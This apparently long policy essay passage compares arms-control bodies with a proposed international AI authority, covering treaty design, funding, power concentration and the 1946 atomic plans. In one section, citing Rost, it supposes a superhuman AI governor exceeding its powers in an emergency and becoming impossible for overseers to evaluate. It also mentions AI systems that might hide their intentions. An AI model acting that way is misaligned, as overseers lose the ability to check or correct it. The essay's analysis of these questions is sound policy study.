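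By July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, no member had demanded a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No request has come to light since. Yet in the Convention's first five years American officials accused Iran of cheating, and the United States, Israel and several allies still believe Iran has a secret chemical weapons programme, according to *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran.

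Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. If inspectors find nothing in three and a half days, a guilty state is publicly cleared. Naming the right building may expose a spy, and the accused state can demand an inspection in return.

This caution can let violations continue. Assad went on using chemical weapons after the OPCW had verified the destruction of his declared stockpile (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). Between March 2025 and early 2026, OPCW staff visited 20 locations in Syria and concluded that at least two might be sites the government should have declared (OPCW, 2026), which is the kind of site challenge inspections are meant to find.

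Members have also neglected the practical arrangements for inspections. By the end of May 2025, 51 of them had not named the airports or border crossings where a team could enter, and 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies for inspectors. Inspectors could normally serve only seven years, so experienced ones had to leave until members began to allow rehiring.

The OPCW has instead sent special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain, among other places. These missions have been useful, but they need the host state's consent. Members have not used the one tool designed for states that refuse it.

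### One veto on the Wassenaar list

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar members have been able to make only some of the updates their control list needs. In 2025 a Russian veto kept several proposed items off the list, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. Members still agreed on less contentious changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. Members can still revise old entries, but they struggle to add new technology, where a shared list matters most. Admissions also require consensus, and Russia has kept Montenegro out, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*.

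Many members have acted outside the group. In September 2024 the United States put its own controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making tools, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with matching rules. A year later the European Commission added items to the EU's list. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that this was the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus. WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia.

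SIPRI found no significant effort to dismantle the export-control groups, so governments evidently still value them. But the new arrangements have shifted influence among Wassenaar's members. As members, India, Mexico and South Africa could have blocked a new entry on the shared list or bargained over its wording, but they have no vote on American or European rules.

### Late dues and flat budgets

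The OPCW's members approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027 (OPCW, 2025), and 32 of them were already behind with their dues. On 23 November 2026 the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the year's budget was missing. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that American arrears were the main cause, that Dallafior would pause operational work in December, and that the destruction of banned munitions in Syria might have to stop.

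By mid-October the United States had paid only about 20 per cent of its dues for the year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Washington Post* report. The United States often pays international bodies late in the year because its budget year starts in October. But the shortfall of about €21 million is more than twice the €8–9 million that the OPCW aims to keep in reserve for such gaps.

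A powerful member can evidently cripple a control body whose work it says it wants. Stricker (2026) reports in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had identified two of the agencies affected by Washington's withholding of funds as directly advancing American national security. Nobody has shown that Washington is withholding the money to change the OPCW's findings, as Bustani believed it threatened to do in 2002.

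The IAEA has faced late payments and flat budgets at the same time. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. The budget follows a rule of zero nominal growth, so it does not rise even to match inflation. If prices rose 3 per cent a year, ten such budgets in a row would reduce what the agency can buy by about a quarter. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* called the effect "real cuts" that could not continue indefinitely without harming the agency's work, but the EU still supported the 2027 budget for the sake of consensus.

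The policy goes back to the Geneva Group, a group of large, mainly Western contributors that in the 1980s began pressing UN bodies to hold their budgets level. The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column co-written by a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors-general, reports that the United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the agency's dues and increasingly pay late. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The agency was still operating in September, but its money problems continued.

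IAEA members, like OPCW members, lose their vote after two years of arrears. The IAEA has no other penalty for late payment, so a large contributor can pay many months late every year and keep its vote.

The agency planned to use a total of €759 million in 2026, with more than 40 per cent coming from outside the regular budget. Much of this is voluntary money, which, according to the column, can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. A shortage of money can therefore lead to capture, much as UNSCOM's lack of its own inspectors did.

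### North Korea's exit

North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but samples taken by inspectors suggested that it had done so several times. The inspectors suspected that two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex held the waste that would settle the question. In February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection. After looking at American satellite photographs of the sites, the Board of Governors gave North Korea a month to comply.

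North Korea refused and announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT, which lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Board reported the case to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

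In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor, which destroyed much of the evidence inspectors needed, and in June it left the IAEA. The Pentagon drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter helped bring about a deal that October, in which North Korea froze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The United States negotiated the terms, and the agency's inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

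The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. No other state has left the treaty, and its parties have never formally agreed whether North Korea is still one of them.

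The right to refuse new tasks protects members from a body that seeks too much power. The right to leave protects them further, but it can also protect a state that has cheated. The NPT did not require North Korea to settle the earlier accusation of cheating before it left. The IAEA also seems to have become more cautious. It has not formally demanded a special inspection since 1993, even after Syria allowed inspectors only one visit, in 2008, to the remains of a building that was very likely a secret reactor.

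### How often international organisations die

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray found that about 52 per cent of the international economic organisations she examined were active, 10 per cent were dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies" that still operated but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations that could attract good staff and had some freedom over policy were more likely to be active.

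Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815, more than a third of which have formally ceased to exist. In *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identified outside shocks as a leading cause of such endings. New organisations, those with few members and those without a central structure were the most likely to die.

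In *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021), Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra compared the lifespans of 150 organisations and found that those with larger secretariats tended to last longer. A large staff may help an organisation adapt and defend itself, but governments may also give more staff to organisations they already value.

On these measures the IAEA and the OPCW should survive, since both have nearly worldwide membership, large staffs and decades of history. They are more at risk of becoming zombies, though Gray's percentages are little help in judging how likely that is. Economic bodies can point to tariffs cut or roads built, but a control body succeeds largely by preventing weapons from being made, which is harder to show.

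Samples of this kind usually also leave out groups without a permanent secretariat, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. There have been too few control bodies to produce separate statistics for them. CoCom closed after the Soviet bloc broke up, and the Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in 2007, four years after the invasion of Iraq removed the government it had inspected. An AI authority founded without the United States and China would be new and would probably have few members, which are two of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's risk factors.

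### Is a weak body the safe failure?

When an AI authority is weak, the dangerous technology remains, and states that can act alone may do so. People who fear an authority that is too powerful may still see weakness as the safer way for it to fail. They have a good argument about the body itself, because one short of money, votes or access cannot dominate anyone, and its members can repair it later, as they did with nuclear safeguards after the discoveries in Iraq.

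The case of Syria supports this objection. In 2013, OPCW supervision of Syria's disarmament replaced the threatened air strikes. By April 2018, the joint mechanism for identifying who carried out chemical attacks had lapsed. One week after the Douma attack, American, British and French forces bombed three Syrian sites based on their own intelligence, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene.

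Israel had done something similar in September 2007, when it bombed the suspected Syrian reactor. The IAEA had not known about the building, partly because Syria had no Additional Protocol. Israel acted on its own evidence and gave the agency no chance to check it first.

Strong states also bypass control bodies that are working well. UNMOVIC had money, staff and wide access in Iraq when the United States invaded in 2003. In April 2017 American missiles hit a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, although the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism still existed and could have investigated. More funding for inspectors would not have prevented the invasion or the missile strike.

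Powerful governments also often weaken a control body themselves and then cite its weakness as a reason to act alone. The United States is the OPCW's largest contributor and the main reason for its shortfall, and Russia vetoed the mechanism that had blamed its ally.

Some states lose much more than others when a control body weakens. If an AI authority could no longer inspect data centres, the United States and China would still have satellites, intelligence services and control over much of the supply of chips. A country such as Barbados would have to rely on what one of them said about a rival's training run, and would have little say in what either did next.

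## The argument that an AI authority would concentrate power

Some critics fear a strong AI authority more than a weak one. In 2023, when campaigners were calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs, Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that such a halt could plausibly last more than a few decades only under a global police state. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* goes further and concludes that the global governance needed to enforce a pause would make permanent tyranny too likely for the pause to be worth it.

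The argument is easiest to judge as four premises and a conclusion:

1. To work, an AI authority needs strong powers over chips, training runs and research.
2. Control bodies outgrow their mandates.
3. The growth serves the strongest members.
4. Other states cannot refuse the new tasks or leave.
5. The authority therefore becomes concentrated power, meaning control that nobody can effectively check or remove.

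### How much power the job takes

The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing advanced chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

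The treaty would also forbid research that makes general AI models more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

A halt that lasts for decades does seem to need powers of this kind, but most other functions of an AI authority do not. Advice and standards need hardly any power, and verification is fairly easy for now, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Miotti (2026) mentions in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

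Supporters of chip controls also think warnings of tyranny are exaggerated. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls it nonsense to describe ordinary enforcement as a "global totalitarian surveillance state", because governments already control goods this way in many industries. That is a good answer for export controls but not for the research ban, because the nearest precedents for such a ban, restrictions on publishing nuclear research and bans on human cloning, affect far less everyday work than a ban on better AI methods would.

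### A threshold that has to shrink

The historical evidence that control bodies outgrow their mandates is mixed. The IAEA's largest expansion rested on treaties that states ratified, and its staff tried for decades without success to win power over reactor safety. But falling training costs would put an AI authority under a pressure to expand that the IAEA and the OPCW have not faced.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year. To keep the same hold on capability, the authority would have to lower its limit on unmonitored chips just as fast. The 16-chip limit would fall to about 5.3 chips after one year, 1.8 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four. A fifth of a chip has less raw processing power than the best gaming graphics card of 2022. At 2025 prices, the smallest set of chips that inspectors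 had to find would cost about $500,000 at the start and about $18,500 after three years. These figures are calculated from the cited rate and are not a forecast.

A slower trend would not help much. Matthew Barnett cites an estimate from computer vision that the computation needed halves about every nine months, which would bring the limit down to one chip after three years. He also notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that raised the cost of making chips by 1,000 per cent might gain only a decade. The authority would start with data centres, move on to universities and small companies, and eventually reach people's own computers.

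Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and call the monitoring of consumer computers morally undesirable. They propose the research ban to avoid it, since the trend depends on people finding better methods. But the ban would expand the authority's powers in a different way. It might later have to cover other approaches to AI, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. If somebody trained a dangerous model anyway, the authority would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

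A temporary halt may also last longer than its founders intend. In 2011 Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Matthew Barnett expects the same with AI because the main worry is that a system might hide its intentions, and no developer could prove that its system doesn't. Some moratoriums end quickly, as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research did, but those scientists could show that their experiments were safe.

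Founders could write the shrinking limit into the treaty as a formula for every member to ratify. The authority's growth would then be an expansion its members had agreed to, not mission creep, though the owners of ordinary computers might see little difference. Members could also resist the pressure to expand, leave the limit where it was, and accept a weak authority and the spread of dangerous models. That seems at least as likely as a worldwide search of home computers, which every government would have to carry out against its own citizens.

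### Who would gain from the growth

There is good evidence that the growth of international organisations tends to serve their strongest members. Liu found that organisations' new work follows the strongest member's priorities, and the United States used UNSCOM's access to spy on Iraq. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) adds that a central body may be easier to capture, because anyone seeking influence has only one place to lobby.

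They also note that when governance is split among many institutions, only rich states can send delegates to every forum, so breaking up an AI authority would not necessarily protect small countries.

An AI authority's two strongest members would probably distrust each other. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the coalition, because a halt would not be effective without both. Each would block expansions of the authority's powers that helped only the other, much as Russia has blocked additions to the Wassenaar list. They would have less reason to block expansions that suited them both, such as rules that kept every other country's AI industry small, so their rivalry would protect other countries much less than it protected the two of them.

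### Refusing and leaving

Countries would have less room to refuse an AI halt than they have to refuse nuclear safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed outside the NPT for more than fifty years, and the treaty has survived. Scher and colleagues think that any country building superintelligence would threaten all the others, so their treaty would have to apply even to states that never signed it. Coalition members would begin with export controls and sanctions and could then disrupt a project by other means. Matthew Barnett warns that this might mean war with countries that refuse to join.

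The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving abroad. The same would be true of an AI researcher whose work was illegal in every country.

Matthew Barnett's own comparison with tax havens suggests that an AI authority might instead be weak. Governments have repeatedly failed to close tax havens because any one country can profit by refusing to cooperate, and AI would offer much larger profits. If governments cannot stop small tax havens, they might not be able to stop a determined state from training AI either. Barnett accepts that the comparison can be read as showing either that a lasting halt is infeasible or that it would take terrible methods.

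Cihon and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which a central body will probably have to choose between strict rules and a large membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement settled for pledges with few legal duties, partly so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate.

Countries that depend on imported chips would find it very hard to refuse or leave. The United States could leave at any time, and China probably could too, with some losses. The premise is therefore true of most states but not of the two strongest, so an AI authority is more likely to become a means for those two governments to control the rest than to rule over everyone.

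### Why the nuclear record may mislead

The first four premises could all be true of a body that its members could still dissolve. The IAEA and the OPCW have never come close to unchecked power, which counts in favour of an AI authority. But the nuclear comparison may be too reassuring, for two reasons.

An IAEA inspector gains no power by measuring enriched uranium, and the agency's samples are far too small to make a bomb. An inspector who tests a frontier AI model has to run it, and anyone who can run the model can also use it. Officials with that access could have the model search private messages, write propaganda or break into a government's network.

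Control bodies also depend on staff who can refuse orders or speak out. OPCW inspectors leaked their disagreement over Douma, and although the evidence later went against them, member states learned of the dispute. An authority that used AI to watch chips, analyse evidence and draft findings would need fewer employees, and obedient software would not resign or go to the press. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions "treaty bots", AI systems that could verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties. States that distrust each other might find such systems attractive, but no official would be there to object to an unjust order.

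How much this argument matters depends on the authority's role, which could range from just keeping a register of advanced chips to owning the world's only frontier laboratory.

| | Register of chips | Owner of the only frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Locations, owners and numbers of chips | The most capable AI systems in the world |
| How it might grow | Registers smaller and smaller owners | Finds new uses for its own systems |
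| What a powerful member could take | A list of rivals' data centres | The systems themselves |
| What a state loses by leaving | Little, since it keeps its chips | Access to the best AI |
| Who could check it | Governments, companies and independent experts | Almost nobody, since no outsider has comparable systems |

The register could still do harm, especially if an enemy used it to choose targets. But it could not give orders, so the five-step argument fails at its first step. The argument is much stronger against the laboratory, where a few officials would control something that every government wanted. An authority could also move from one extreme towards the other. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for ending their halt might include a globally monitored AI project, though they do not say that the authority would own it.

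### The older debate about world government

In 1795 Immanuel Kant preferred a federation of free states to a single global power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). He thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a "soulless despotism" would end in anarchy. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) explains his other worry. Today other states can remove a tyrant or take in the people who escape, but a global tyrant would have no rivals and the victims would have nowhere to go.

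Nuclear weapons made the idea more attractive. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr was more cautious. According to Sabella's *The Peril and Promise of World Community*, he thought that international institutions needed "preponderant collective power" to be effective, but also limits to keep them from becoming tyrannical. He also feared that a world state would have to rule by authoritarian means if its peoples had no real sense of community. Yet around 1960 he and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary, though neither could say how to create one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it.

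The political theorist Daniel Deudney replies to Kant that governments often use foreign enemies to justify conscription, heavy taxes and repression, and that a world government would have no foreign enemies. This reply works badly for an AI authority, which could always point to the threat of a hidden training run. That threat would become more believable as the necessary hardware got smaller.

On Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, though he admitted that the figure involved guesswork. He warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for creating such a government, but added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, thought that even if a world government existed,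 the chance of it becoming totalitarian within a century or two was far less than 50 per cent. Neither estimate is much of a guide to the risk from a body that controls a single technology.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world that prevents cheap, catastrophic technologies by making everyone wear a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that computers monitor for suspicious behaviour. In a later paper on the timing of superintelligence, published in 2026, he writes that tight enforcement of an international ban on its development might eventually lead to global totalitarianism, while loose enforcement would leave development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states.

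Bostrom is also wary of giving an international body wide discretion over when to lift a ban. Officials who are neither very old nor very ill may have good personal reasons to wait a few decades for a safer system. By then, new officials in the same position may want to wait again.

An AI authority would have much narrower powers than a world government, since it would have no general power to tax, police or make law. To argue that it would still concentrate power, critics must assume that advanced AI will matter so much to armies and economies that whoever controls it controls them too. That may well prove true, but it is also the main reason to worry about leaving AI to a few companies.

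### When overseers cannot follow the reasoning

Checks on a powerful body work only if someone can judge what it is doing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers an AI system that is far more capable than people and holds a limited governing role, such as checking treaty compliance. The paper assumes that the system tries to do its job honestly and that humans keep the legal right to shut it down.

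Rost applies six tests to this arrangement and finds that it fails four of them in ways that better technology alone would not fix. Citizens could not follow the system's reasons, so they could not judge whether its power was legitimate. They could not effectively contest its decisions. Its tasks would keep expanding, and a single failure could bring down the whole arrangement. Rost thinks that better institutions might solve the last two problems, but that the first two need new political theory.

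The checks on an AI authority would also fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its head and eventually appoint someone else. These checks work independently only because legislators can tell whether the bank is doing well. If they could not, explanations, hearings and threats of dismissal would all become useless.

Rost describes three ways the system's mandate would grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it had done the earlier ones well. In an emergency, it might exceed its powers, and approval afterwards would be likely if it succeeded. Or the boundaries of its task might be too vague to hold, because most large problems overlap. In the first case, every step would have proper consent, so members could hand over most of their authority without any mission creep.

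Rost's tests come from democratic theory, and existing institutions get mixed results on them. Rost uses this to answer the objection that a superhuman governor is bound to fail. The mixed results show that the tests are meaningful, but not that a superhuman system could ever pass them. Rost also analyzes only a single system, and several systems that checked one another might do better. An AI authority run by people would face a milder version of the problem, which would grow as its staff came to rely on AI they could not evaluate.

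### Would an unregulated race be worse?

Supporters of an AI authority reply that power will become concentrated without one. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could be open to authoritarian abuse, since it would centralise AI infrastructure and track researchers, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous. They say that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that a country or coalition that became much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could act as a world government, and that AI might help it stay in power for an extremely long time.

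Many experts see a danger in the present course. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, covers the risk that power will become concentrated among the owners of powerful AI systems. One participant imagined the three largest AI companies amassing data and selling it to a government for surveillance.

The institute's earlier work is less clear about the comparison. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Scher (2025) rated the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship, in four possible futures. They rated it "Mid" for both a coordinated halt and a lightly regulated industry, and "High" only for an American national project to dominate AI. But they do not expect light regulation to last, because governments will step in as AI becomes strategically important. A race between companies could therefore turn into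 the national project they fear most.

The claim about one to ten people also assumes that one developer gets far ahead. Bostrom writes that nobody can tell who is leading now and that any lead is a few months. Several companies of similar strength would limit one another. But a lead of a few months might be enough if AI systems began to speed up AI research, as Scher and colleagues think they could.

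Governments can also overrule companies, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. This makes rule by a few executives less likely, but the danger then comes from the government that gives the orders. An AI authority with real power over its strongest members might restrain such a government, but otherwise it would add to those members' power over everyone else.

A halt would also leave open the question of who controls superintelligence. Somebody would have to decide when to lift it, and whoever held that power would also decide who could build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues hope to use the halt to create better institutions, but by then the authority would be an established institution with an interest in the outcome.

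Governments also have options between a race and a permanent regime. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were nearly level and close to building dangerous systems, the two countries could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors would check that the biggest data centres were idle, which would require access to only a small number of sites. The agreement would not require a worldwide search for chips or a ban on research, and it would expire unless both governments renewed it.

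## Limits on what an AI authority may do, own and know

A design safeguard is a rule or technical feature that stops a body from abusing its powers, such as a rule that a suspension ends unless both governments renew it. Most of the safeguards proposed for an AI authority are older than AI, and governments have tried several of them to control nuclear and chemical weapons. Each has a drawback, usually slower action or less technical knowledge.

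### A closed list of powers

Founders can list all of an authority's powers in its treaty and rule out any others, so that members would have to ratify an amendment before it could do anything new. This prevents officials and majorities from reading new powers into general clauses or a treaty's silence, as the World Bank's lawyers and supporters of the OPCW's 2018 vote on Syria did.

Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their draft treaty defines the "dangerous AI activities" it covers but lets the authority's technical body change the definition as it works. Staff could therefore bring a new kind of research under the ban without any parliament's approval, unless a member of the ruling council vetoed the change. Scher and colleagues allow this because researchers might invent methods that fall outside a fixed definition.

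Formally amending a treaty can be very slow. In 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board of Governors from 35 seats to 43. Two-thirds of the members have to accept it, and more than 25 years later too few had done so. At that pace, a compute threshold written into a treaty would be out of date long before members could change it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quicker route for technical changes to its annexes. A change takes effect if no member objects within 90 days, and the Conference settles any objection. In November 2019 the Conference used this route to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of chemicals under the strictest control, and the addition took effect the following June.

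An AI treaty could allow a quick procedure for changing numerical thresholds but require ratification for new kinds of power, such as inspecting how people run models. The Americans who planned an atomic authority in 1946 also expected their rules to need changing, because new discoveries would shift the line between dangerous and safe work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) distinguished changes that individual nations would have to approve from those that a UN organ or the authority's own staff could decide. But lowering a threshold can also expand the authority's power. Repeated reductions would eventually bring personal computers under the treaty, so it would need a floor that only ratification could lower.

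### Expiry dates

A power with an expiry date ends unless members renew it. Without one, a single government with a veto can keep a measure going after most others want to stop. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 with no end date, so lifting them took a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. The sanctions lasted until May 2003 despite severe hardship for Iraqi civilians. The Council later wrote time limits into some sanctions, including an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea that lapsed after a year.

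The drawback of an end date is that a violator's friends can refuse to renew. Russia ended the joint mechanism that way after it had blamed Syria. An end date can also remove a framework that quarrelling governments might have returned to. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so it could not last beyond February 2026. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Russia had already stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, though both governments said they would keep to the limits.

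For an AI halt, expiry would be more dangerous. Developers would know the date in advance, and could stockpile chips and start their largest training runs the day the halt ended. Scher and colleagues therefore set conditions for lifting their halt instead of a date. One condition might be years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But experts would have to judge whether the field had met that condition, and many of them would probably work for the authority.

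Members can also remove an expiry clause. The NPT's founders gave it 25 years, after which a conference would decide its future. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons lost the chance to make later renewals depend on disarmament by the states that had them. An AI treaty could forbid indefinite extension without new ratification, and set a separate term for each of the authority's powers. A register of chips could run for decades, while the power to halt training might need renewal every two years.

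### Separate hands for rules, inspections and punishment

Founders can also divide the work, so that one body writes the rules, another reports the facts, and a third decides on violations and penalties. This would prevent a body from judging its own work, which the OPCW did over Douma. The order against Anthropic had a similar flaw, since one department set the requirement, assessed the danger and enforced the result.

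In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the director-general and approve challenge inspections. Its members could also veto the technical body's decisions. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own data centres. Dividing these powers would protect other members more than the draft's dispute process would.

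Separating the power to inspect from the power to punish slows enforcement, as the long route from inspections in Iran to UN sanctions shows. Domestic legal systems handle urgent cases with temporary orders that a judge must soon confirm. Similarly, an AI authority's inspectors could freeze a training run for two weeks, after which the run could resume unless a separate panel extended the freeze.

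Separating inspection from development may also leave inspectors less skilled. The planners of 1946 wanted the same organisation to develop and control nuclear energy. They thought that a purely policing body would attract weaker staff, and that people who ran nuclear plants would know better where cheating could occur.

### The 1946 plan for international ownership

A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published the plan in March 1946. The committee's consultants wrote most of it, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company, and guided by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority would mine the world's uranium and thorium, own the stockpiles, and run the plants that could produce material for bombs. Countries and companies could operate research reactors, make radioactive isotopes for medicine and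 eventually run power reactors on fuel leased from the authority.

The consultants doubted that inspectors could control nationally owned plants, because inspectors would have to judge each owner's intentions. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation whatever its purpose. According to the text on Atomic Archive, a secret programme to make bombs would need so many separate steps that nobody could hide the whole effort. Under the 16-chip limit in the draft AI treaty, inspectors would likewise only have to find an unregistered cluster, not prove what it was for.

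The authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. In 1946 the plants were all in the United States, so other governments could only trust American intentions or start their own programmes. Under the plan, if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. The consultants relied on this balance and did not expect UN guards to hold a plant against the country around it. Seizure would give a clear warning, and the country responsible would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war. Small stockpiles would also limit what it could take.

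This arrangement protected the authority's property from a host country. To protect the rest of the world from the authority, the consultants proposed that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They also wanted to leave as much work as possible in national and private hands, in case centralisation made "the price of security seem too high".

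### Baruch's changes and the Soviet objection

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he asked for swift and certain punishment and insisted that no country be able to veto penalties for its own violations. He warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving too little time for a long debate. Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

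The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, attacked the plan in February 1947, saying that it aimed at an American monopoly and postponed a ban on atomic weapons indefinitely, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He also said that removing the veto broke the UN Charter and assumed from the start that the great powers would be the ones to cheat. He accepted that the Council should punish violators and that inspectors could make some decisions by majority. In March he said that unlimited control by an authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. His colleague Andrei Vyshinsky later objected that international ownership denied the sovereignty of states, according to a document in the National Library of New Zealand.

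The UN commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). According to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it was dead in practice by early 1947.

Keeping the veto would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up (Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). So the plan's failure is weak evidence of how an authority that owned the plants would have behaved. But the complaint about monopoly would arise again with AI, because any halt would begin while a few American companies held the strongest models.

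### Why spreading ownership works badly for AI models

The 1946 balance depended on a long and visible delay between seizing a plant and having bombs. A government that took a frontier model from an authority's data centre could run it the same day. It might not need to seize anything, because copying the file would leave the original in place and give no warning. Storing the model in five countries would also give thieves five places to steal it from.

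The idea works better for computing power. A country that seized a fifth of the authority's chips would gain only a fifth of the authority's capacity, and everyone would notice. But it would be safer to bar the authority from owning frontier models or large data centres, because either could become the private source of power that critics fear.

The rule has two drawbacks. Baruch argued that an authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognise misuse, and an AI authority without models of its own would have to test models on their developers' machines, often with the developers' help. It would also have less to offer poorer countries in return for inspection, including less of the computing power Belfield has in mind. One compromise would be to give the authority a small data centre, with a maximum size fixed in the treaty, and donated computing time that it would allocate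 but not own.

### Inspecting without learning the secrets

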